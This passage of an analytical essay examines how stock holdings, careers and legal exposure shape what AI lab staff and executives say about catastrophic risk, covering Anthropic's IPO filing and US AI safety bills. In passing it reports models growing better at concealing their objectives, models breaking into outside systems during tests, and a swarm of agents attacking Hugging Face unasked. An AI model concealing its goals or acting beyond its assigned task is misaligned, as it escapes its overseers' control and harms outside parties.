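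However, 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously. Some may just dislike publicity, but the number suggests that a good many expected repercussions if they gave their names. The risk was presumably greater at Meta, whose chief executive disagreed with the letter. Some who signed by name went well beyond the agreed text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

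The letter is therefore decent evidence that worry is common and respectable inside the labs, but it does little to show that employees would give up money to act on that worry.

That November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported claims that were more threatening to the companies. More than two dozen sources described a debate at the two labs over unreleased models. They said many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some insiders expect a technical fix, and others want to stop training new models altogether. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

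A lab that cannot release its best models loses revenue, so an employee with shares has a financial reason not to spread this idea. The article appeared five days after Anthropic went public. The sources were anonymous, so they could not have been seeking fame either. If lab staff as a group were hiding a belief that the danger is exaggerated, anonymous interviews should have revealed it, but what the sources said was more alarming than the companies' official statements.

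But two dozen people are well under 1% of the combined staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and people who agree to talk to a reporter about an internal dispute have usually taken a side. The article shows that serious alarm exists inside both companies, but not how common it is.

OpenAI employees also challenged the company's president, Greg Brockman, over his donations to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an election fund that can spend without limit) that supports candidates who favour the AI industry. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the dispute. The group had said that Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million in two equal parts. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), employees criticised the first $25 million as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation.

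In May 2026 they raised the matter with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. An employee told Transformer that the meeting was tense (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June OpenAI said in a post that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more.

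The employees may not have caused this. The group had expected the second payment by the end of March, so the payment was already late when the employees met Lehane. Still, Brockman addressed his message to them, and it was close to an apology.

Their objections ran against their financial interest if lighter regulation would have raised the value of their shares. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) describes how some of them also spent their own money on the other side. However, they complained together and mostly in private, to a company that spends nearly half its revenue on stock awards to keep them. Engineers whom a company needs this much can say things to its president that most employees can't.

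### Hiring, colleagues and safety teams

Some of the labs' practices encourage staff to take danger seriously. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on the workplace forum Blind, "I was honest and said no, I would not be happy". Fore links the question to Amodei's concern about whether people who join for the money will stay committed to the company's mission.

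The question can filter out only people who answer honestly, and applicants can now read about it before the interview. Some reportedly pay more than $4,000 for coaching. If 50 of 100 applicants would truly accept the loss and say so, and 10 of the other 50 pretend, 83% of those who pass are sincere. If 40 pretend, only 56% are, barely more than the 50% expected from hiring at random. The question also comes before the applicant has any shares. Someone who sincerely accepts the loss at the interview may feel differently once she has shares worth $5 million and a mortgage.

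Colleagues probably have a stronger effect than the interview. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed the July letter, an employee who thinks the fear of extinction is silly has the awkward opinion. Since most signatures were public, her colleagues could see that hers was missing. This gives people at Anthropic a social reason to sound more worried than they are, and safety teams elsewhere may face similar pressure.

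Members of those teams also have a professional stake in the danger being taken seriously. Executives who believe that models might escape human control have reason to give alignment researchers more staff, computing power and a say over releases, and the researchers lose all three if executives stop believing it. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. When he resigned in May 2024, he complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) recounts, and OpenAI dissolved the team. He may well have been right, but he was also describing his own team's loss of influence.

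After his criticism, Leike moved to Anthropic, and his name is near the top of the July letter. A well-known safety researcher who denounces one lab can expect an offer from another, with a new grant of shares. A salesperson at the same company has a similar kind of financial stake but nothing to gain professionally from alarm, so she has a clearer interest in playing the danger down.

Both pulls are strong for safety researchers, and which one wins probably depends on the subject. A warning about the whole industry earns a researcher respect from colleagues and does little harm to the value of her shares, especially if the proposed remedy would slow every lab equally. A warning that her own employer's next model is unsafe to release could cost both her and her colleagues money. In 2026 hundreds of employees signed warnings about the industry, while warnings about a specific employer's model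 reached the public mostly through anonymous sources. Evan Hubinger, who criticised Anthropic openly and kept his job, was one of a few exceptions.

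## Lab executives: whether warnings of catastrophe help or hurt the company

Executives have more reason than their employees to choose words for effect, because an executive's words can move the share price. If a television interview raised Anthropic's share price by 0.1%, an employee with $5 million in stock would gain $5,000, while Dario Amodei would gain about $20 million.

It is less clear what an executive who cared only about the share price would say about AI. He might say that it is safe, but many critics think the share price would benefit more if he said that it could kill everyone.

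### What the executives own

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about 240 million shares before the flotation, or roughly 1.4% of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the offer price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion, and all seven together about $140 billion. All seven planned to sell some shares in the offering, so they probably own a little less now. Amodei lost about $2.9 billion on paper when the shares fell on their second day of trading.

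A second $10 billion adds almost nothing to anyone's life, so a founder's losses can't be weighed against his safety the way an employee's savings can. A pause that halved the share price would cost Amodei about $10 billion, some 770 times the official US value of a life. Treating that sum like ordinary savings would imply, absurdly, that no improvement in his own safety could make up for the loss. The founders have also promised to give most of their wealth away. They probably care more about whether Anthropic succeeds and whether people later think they were right to build it.

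Anthropic's founders also have unusual control over the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a stake in the company reportedly worth nearly $30 billion. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he reportedly still holds none directly. But he has invested in other businesses that would gain from an AI boom, such as Helion, a fusion company that hopes to sell electricity to data centres. His place in history also depends on OpenAI.

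Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. He is also the largest shareholder in SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI. Alarm about OpenAI or Anthropic could lead their customers to switch to xAI, and a pause would give xAI time to catch up if it were behind. But a law that restrained his competitors would presumably restrain xAI too.

### The argument that warnings are marketing

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that relies on the hype it claims to oppose. He was mostly complaining about academics and journalists who believed companies' claims about their products and then worried about the consequences. In the AI debate, people now make the same complaint about the companies themselves.

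Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told startup founders in 2025 that talk of extinction had made certain businesses look more powerful and helped them raise money. Ng also has a stake, because he runs a fund that builds AI startups, and laws inspired by fear of extinction could burden them.

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. If AI could kill everyone, it must be extremely capable, or soon will be.
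2. Anything that capable must be worth a great deal to whoever sells it.
3. Investors therefore buy shares, engineers apply for jobs and customers sign contracts.

People can reasonably infer that a dangerous AI system is capable, since a weak one could not defeat humanity. But most warnings about extinction concern future systems, so a customer who accepts one learns little about the chatbot on sale today. The inference works better for narrower dangers. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 because people might misuse it to produce disinformation. Newspapers around the world then reported that OpenAI had a program that wrote convincing prose.

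A capable model is not necessarily valuable to customers. A bank wants software that does what the bank asks, so a model's intelligence doesn't make it more attractive if it might copy itself to another server and resist shutdown. Warnings that people could misuse a model don't have this drawback, because a model that can help a criminal break into a network can also help the network's owner defend it.

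A company that warns of catastrophe also shares the benefit with its competitors. If Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, convinces the world that AI is frighteningly powerful, Google and OpenAI look more valuable too. But an official who resents the warning will probably retaliate against Anthropic.

### Replies to the marketing argument

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects as "clearly false" the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe to market their products, along with similar claims. One of these is that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms. The most popular, regulatory capture, is really an argument about particular laws.

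Alexander replies that plenty of people with nothing to sell are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers known as the godfathers of AI, both began warning the public in 2023. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he left Anthropic. The third godfather, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

This reply shows that the fear of extinction did not start as marketing, but it doesn't show why executives repeat it. Dentists agree that sugar rots teeth, and a toothpaste company may still advertise that fact in order to sell toothpaste. Alexander also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is not quite right about Hinton, who worked at Google for a decade before resigning to speak freely.

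Alexander's evidence about Amodei is better. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he discussed the danger from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. He could not have been promoting his company, which he founded seven years later. The episode is consistent with selection, but it doesn't rule out that his worries are also good for business, or that he stresses the ones that are.

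Companies that never warned of catastrophe have also raised plenty of money. Meta can afford enormous pay offers, and the French lab Mistral has attracted large investors while showing little interest in extinction risk. If frightening people were an easy way to sell AI, more companies would presumably have tried it. This isn't conclusive, because Anthropic, which does warn of catastrophe, has far outgrown Mistral, though its better models are a simpler explanation for that than its warnings.

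A company that wants investors to think its technology is powerful can simply tell them so. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus predicted AI would transform every part of the economy more than industrialization, electricity or the internet did. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes a passage on curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. It is hard to see how much a hint about extinction could add to these claims. A defender of the marketing argument could answer that people believe confessions more readily than boasts, so a company gains more by sounding afraid of its product than by praising it. That is possible, but only while listeners think the confession hurts the company.

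Warnings can also hurt the company, mainly because governments may act on them. Suppose a warning convinces investors that a company will be worth 5% more if governments leave it alone, but also raises the chance of a law that would halve its value. The warning raises the share price only if it adds less than about 9.5 percentage points to that chance. Nobody knows how much a warning changes either the valuation or the chance of such a law. An executive might reasonably have expected no such law in 2019, but that expectation would be much harder to defend in 2026.

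### Evidence from investors and customers

Nobody seems to have properly measured how talk of risk affects an AI company's share price, its sales or public trust in it. The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's flotation, which followed an autumn in which Amodei called for the industry to slow down and warned that, within six to twelve months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents in taking over the internet.

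Despite its chief executive's warnings of catastrophe, Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day (*Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, The Irish Times, 2026). The warnings did not ruin demand, but nobody can tell whether they increased it, because Anthropic had just reported quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. A company growing that fast would have found buyers even if its chief executive had never mentioned danger.

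Customer behavior is weak evidence against the marketing argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers 45% disappointing by Anthropic's standards and says the company struggled against OpenAI that quarter, mainly because its models were not as good as OpenAI's. Warnings from Anthropic's staff and chief executive were loudest in that quarter, which ran from July to September. If the warnings brought in business, they didn't bring in enough to make up for the less impressive models.

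Anthropic's share price may eventually provide more evidence of how warnings affect the company, but not soon. By early December, the shares had traded for just over two weeks, and the price had swung sharply in the first two days. If a warning typically moved the price by 2%, and other news moved it by about 6% on an ordinary day, a researcher would need around 70 separate warnings to be reasonably sure of detecting the effect.

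Investors may also have a good reason to ignore the risk of extinction while worrying about regulation. Suppose an investor is choosing between a share in an AI company and a government bond, and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone. If that happens, the share and the bond both become worthless, so the risk gives her no reason to prefer the bond. If she instead thinks there is a 20% chance of a safety law that would halve the value of the share, the share's expected value falls by 10% and the bond's does not.

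### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company must file with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Lawyers had been looking forward to seeing it. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how the filing might word the possibility that the company could end civilisation. The State of AI, an industry website, pointed out that playing down the danger would contradict Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who had publicly put it above 10%.

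A prospectus is a useful test because investors who lose money can sue over an important falsehood or omission in it, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that exaggerates its prospects can expect a lawsuit, but one that exaggerates its risks is seldom sued, because investors have little to complain about if the shares do better than they feared. Lawyers therefore tend to include every risk they can think of. This makes a warning in an S-1 weak evidence that the company considers the danger likely, and what the company avoids saying is more informative.

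Anthropic worded its warning about extinction cautiously, writing that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people built and ran it without proper safeguards. In that sentence, Anthropic gives no probability or opinion of its own, and it refers to advanced AI in general. ABC News nevertheless reported that Anthropic had said its own products could pose an existential risk.

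Anthropic was blunter about what its models can already do. It told investors that its most capable models could meaningfully help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards were incomplete and had already failed in some cases. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic also disclosed that four models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

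Most of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing describes danger in financial terms. The company wrote that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". It also warned that losses from a catastrophe might exceed what any insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) notes that the company also listed extra safety testing as a possible competitive disadvantage.

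Anthropic has already lost a customer because of its caution. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, because other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

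Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI's dangers are themselves a risk because they "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). This disclosure is direct evidence that Anthropic's lawyers think its warnings could cost the company money. For example, a plaintiff whose company suffered an AI-driven break-in could read Amodei's interviews aloud to a jury to show that he knew it might happen.

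Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic presents its carefulness as a selling point. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the founders' letter to shareholders, which describes a company founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". On the cover page, Anthropic presents its unusual legal structure as part of its commitment to safety. This pitch works only if AI is dangerous enough to make carefulness worth paying extra for. The danger must also be one that Anthropic can manage, because a danger that nobody can manage would be a reason not to invest in AI at all.

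### Whether the filing was extreme or mild

Journalists mostly thought the filing was extreme. Mills called its risk factors the "wildest" in the history of share offerings, and Nolan used the same adjective. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger from AI is very high, complained instead that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

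They disagree mainly because they compared the filing with different things. Journalists compared it with other prospectuses. Anthropic spent 93 or 94 pages on risk, depending on the count. Ortutay puts the full filing at 335 pages and notes that SpaceX spent 38 of its more than 250 pages on risk. By Mills's figures, Anthropic's risk section had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public in 2012.

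Length is a poor measure of alarm. Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that few people consider a threat to humanity, wrote 50,400 words. Many of Anthropic's pages concern ordinary financial risks, such as $750 billion in commitments for computing power it might not need.

The wording is a better guide, and it was unusual. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have generally described AI risk in their annual reports as inaccurate or biased output, copyright claims, security problems and new regulation. SpaceX warned that Grok, xAI's chatbot, has "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes that might produce explicit content or misinformation and damage the company's reputation. These are much larger or more varied businesses, and their executives have mostly talked less about extinction, so their lawyers had fewer public statements to be consistent with. OpenAI's lawyers, like Anthropic's, will have to take their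 executives' warnings into account.

Mowshowitz compared the filing with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere, which reveals more about their incentives because the same people are addressing different audiences. Nolan gives Amodei's p(doom) as 10% to 25%. When Amodei first used that range, in a 2023 podcast interview, he meant something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which includes disasters that leave survivors. Even so, a 10% chance of such a disaster is far more alarming than an unquantified concern that somebody has raised.

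Amodei has also been milder on television. In September 2026, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, complains that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res is Nate Soares, who runs a safety nonprofit and wants the labs to stop, so he has his own reasons to look for inconsistency. Amodei might sincerely think that 10% is not all that high. Lawyers also tend to tell executives to say little before a share sale. Under either explanation, he still sounded less worried as the sale approached, at least on this question. If fear of extinction were a good way to sell shares, he would have had a reason to sound more worried then.

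Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, criticises the filing for a different omission. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks, and found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. He objects that a prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. This is what the law requires, but it means that the 69,800 words are not a full account of the danger.

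### How the effect depends on the audience and the danger

The same warning can help a company with one group of listeners and hurt it with another.

| Audience | How a warning can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | They infer that the technology is ahead of its rivals | They expect new laws, lawsuits or delayed releases |
| Recruits | Worried researchers want to work where people take the problem seriously | Some conclude that nobody should be doing the work |
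| Business customers | They trust a supplier that found a problem and fixed it | They fear that the product will misbehave in their own systems |
| Regulators | They treat the company as a responsible adviser | They take the warning literally and restrict the company |
| Courts | The company can show that it disclosed the danger | A plaintiff can show that the company knew and sold the product anyway |

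The effect of a warning also depends on the danger it describes. Saying that AI in general might one day kill everyone impresses recruits and, for the reason given above, probably does an executive little harm with investors, but it hurts the company if legislators believe it. Saying that a new model is very good at finding security flaws both frightens officials and advertises the model to security companies. If the chief executive admits that the model broke into a stranger's computer during a test, probably no audience will think better of the product, although some might think better of the company for admitting it.

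A company's admissions about its own current models therefore deserve more weight than its statements about AI in general. Anthropic had legal and financial reasons to make those admissions accurate. The company's general statements about extinction are harder to interpret, because an executive could gain or lose by making them and may not know which.

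## Regulation: why incumbent labs and venture investors want different rules

Critics who accuse lab executives of regulatory capture usually mean that the executives want laws that would hurt competitors more than their own labs. Some safety laws would do that and others with nearly the same aims would not, depending mostly on details such as whether they exempt small companies.

### How a company can gain from a law that costs it money

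The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, if the price it can charge rises by more. This can happen when the rule raises its competitors' costs even further, because they then have to charge more or close.

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on audits, paperwork and lawyers. A lab with $30 billion in revenue would spend about 0.02% of its revenue on compliance. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend 25%, turning a $3 million annual profit into a $2 million loss. If the startup closes and half its customers move to the lab, the lab gains $10 million in sales. At a 60% margin, that is $6 million, more than the lab's own compliance bill. If 100 such startups close, the lab gains $600 million.

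A venture capital fund with stakes in 50 such startups would see the same law differently, because together the startups would owe $250 million a year.

The example works only because the compliance cost is fixed. If it were 1% of revenue for every company, large companies would have no advantage. The example also assumes that the startup competes with the lab. Many AI startups buy access to a lab's model and build a product on it, so the lab loses a customer when one of them closes. In October 2025, Amodei answered Sacks's accusation by saying that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. That is a fair reply about startups that buy access to Anthropic's models, but not about those that adapt free, downloadable models to do work that Anthropic would like to sell.

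Bruce Yandle, a former US Federal Trade Commission economist, explained in 1983 how such laws get passed. Baptists in the American South wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also made the bootleggers money. Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in a 2023 essay, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and lab chief executives as the bootleggers.

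Yandle's theory is about why laws pass, and has no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. It applies equally well to a law's opponents. People who sincerely believe in free markets can give a respectable reason for a policy that makes investors money. And one person can fill both roles, as Amodei would if he sincerely wanted a law that also benefited Anthropic.

### How exemptions remove the advantage

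If the law in the example applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the startup would pay nothing. The big lab would still pay its $5 million but would gain no new customers. A company just above the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, so the largest companies would still have some advantage, but only over other large companies.

Legislators often use a compute threshold instead, so that a law applies only to models trained with more than a set number of operations (FLOP). This exempts companies that train small models or build on somebody else's. But it still covers a new lab that has raised billions of dollars to train a large model and has not sold anything yet. A law can avoid that by applying its heavier duties only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

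A threshold fixed in FLOP covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10^17 operations, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost $3.5 million in five years and less than $1 million in ten. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would delay this by only about eight years.

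Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the law. If it is meant to cover only the leading companies, the threshold should rise as their models use more computation. But if models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are dangerous, they remain dangerous when more people can afford to train them. Later models trained with the same amount of computation may well be more dangerous, since researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of it.

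### Who supported which law

The main American proposals of 2024 and 2025 nearly all spared small companies.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta | Andreessen Horowitz and startup groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Asked for weaker enforcement, then leaned towards support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 (2025, law) | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU schemes | Industry groups opposed it; Meta later called it a positive step | Mostly opposed |
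| New York's RAISE Act (2025, law) | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | Industry groups opposed it | Opposed |
| Ten-year federal freeze on state AI laws (2025, defeated) | Opposed | Wanted federal rules to override state ones | Reportedly lobbied for it | Supported |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the state bills. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over a disaster. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing to train, which no ordinary startup could afford.

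This bill would have been useless to labs that mainly wanted to burden small competitors, and most labs opposed it. OpenAI said that the federal government should make rules about national security and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Meta, whose models were then free to download, objected that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

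Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a firm that funds very young startups, also opposed a bill that covered only the largest models and so exempted nearly all the companies they cared about. Their most plausible reason was that many startups adapt downloadable models from large developers, which might stop releasing them if they could be sued over the results. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because of the exemption, since he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

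Anthropic at first asked the legislature to remove most penalties that applied before any harm occurred, and to rely on liability after harm instead. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

SB 53 requires much less. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill and had little to change, because it was already publishing similar plans. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the state was regulating how companies develop AI instead of how people use it, and warned that this could entrench the biggest companies. That warning is hard to reconcile with the revenue threshold, although a startup that hopes to become very large may reasonably care about the rules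 it will face later.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that the RAISE Act's large fines for technical breaches could hurt smaller companies. That would be an odd concern if Anthropic wanted to hurt those companies, as it has been accused of. New York's legislators had already exempted small companies, and they later brought the law close to California's.

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones, is a better test of motives. If following each state's AI law costs $1 million a year, 20 different laws cost $20 million, which hurts a startup far more than it hurts Google. A large company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs should therefore welcome a patchwork of state laws, but Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted to get rid of it. However, the ten-year freeze on state laws would have left little regulation of any kind in place, and the large companies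 may have valued that more than an advantage over startups.

Amodei opposed the freeze, arguing that ten years was too long given the pace of progress, and asked for a national transparency standard instead (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Within days, people on opposite sides of the debate attacked the bill for opposite reasons.

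Sacks thought Anthropic's draft AI safety bill covered too many companies. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

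He has a point about the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and by the middle of 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. California and New York had both chosen 10^26. One innocent explanation is that the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify the riskiest general-purpose models, so Anthropic already has to follow rules based on that figure. Still, of all the measures Anthropic has backed, this one best fits the theory of raising rivals' costs.

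Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that the Commerce Department would be the only agency able to ask for a block.

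The department would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it.

Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators could certify themselves and the labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected such evaluators to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price. The draft would also stop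 state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks it has better provisions than the bill on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

The low threshold would burden smaller companies, while the weak powers would protect Anthropic from the government. Both suit Anthropic, but the weak powers probably mattered more to it. The company had spent most of the year fighting the Trump administration over being labeled a supply-chain risk, and had good reason to fear officials who could switch off its products. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government failing to enforce them against everyone.

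TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". But four days after the leak, the company had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the draft's wording on pre-emption because it was not precise enough.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's requests have become stricter over time. In 2025 he wanted transparency. By June 2026 he thought that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His own essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared legislators to Tolkien's slow-speaking Treebeard. The stricter requests could reflect Amodei's growing worry, or Anthropic's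 growing wealth and ability to absorb more regulation.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

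The essay proposes three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

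In the second part, which appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's flotation, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or organisations they license would test each model, and the government could block its release or even its training.
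- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A new and much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it could help build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

Risk assessments and evaluators are largely fixed costs. Anthropic already bears most of them, so a law would mainly add to the costs of labs that have done less. The waiting period would set the leaders back more, because they have the best models to use for research. If a lab produces a better model every four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep each model out of AI research for half to three-quarters of the time it is the lab's best.

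Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but it lasts only 14 days, about 12% of those four months. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point he fears, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

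The gap between 14 days and 90 is roughly the difference between what Anthropic will do alone and what it will do if everyone has to. A company protecting its profits would behave this way, but so would one that believed slowing down alone would hand the lead to a more reckless competitor.

A slowdown that binds every lab might cost the labs little. If two labs each spend $10 billion on a new generation of models twice a year, and both agree to do it once a year, each saves $10 billion a year and neither falls behind the other. American cigarette makers seem to have benefited similarly when Congress banned their television advertisements from 1971, since most of that advertising had served to take customers from one another. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

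The limits would hurt customers, who would wait longer for better models, and chipmakers, among others. Labs that are behind would gain time to catch up if the limits applied only to the leaders. Chinese labs would also gain time, so Amodei proposes tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. These measures have a security rationale, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

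Investors did not seem to mind the second essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day the essay appeared. That is weak evidence, because the shares had already swung sharply.

### Sacks's alternative: liability

When the first essay appeared, Sacks told the labs that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, they could agree among themselves not to build it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks accused them of wanting competition law suspended so that they could "form a cartel", and of wanting an approval process that would override product liability. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), the centre-left *Washington Monthly* also called the request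 for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

His advice to slow down voluntarily is less helpful than it sounds. The labs say each fears the others will carry on, and competition law may forbid them to agree on a slowdown. But they could ask the government to limit the pace of development directly, which would need no private agreement, and the second essay mostly does that.

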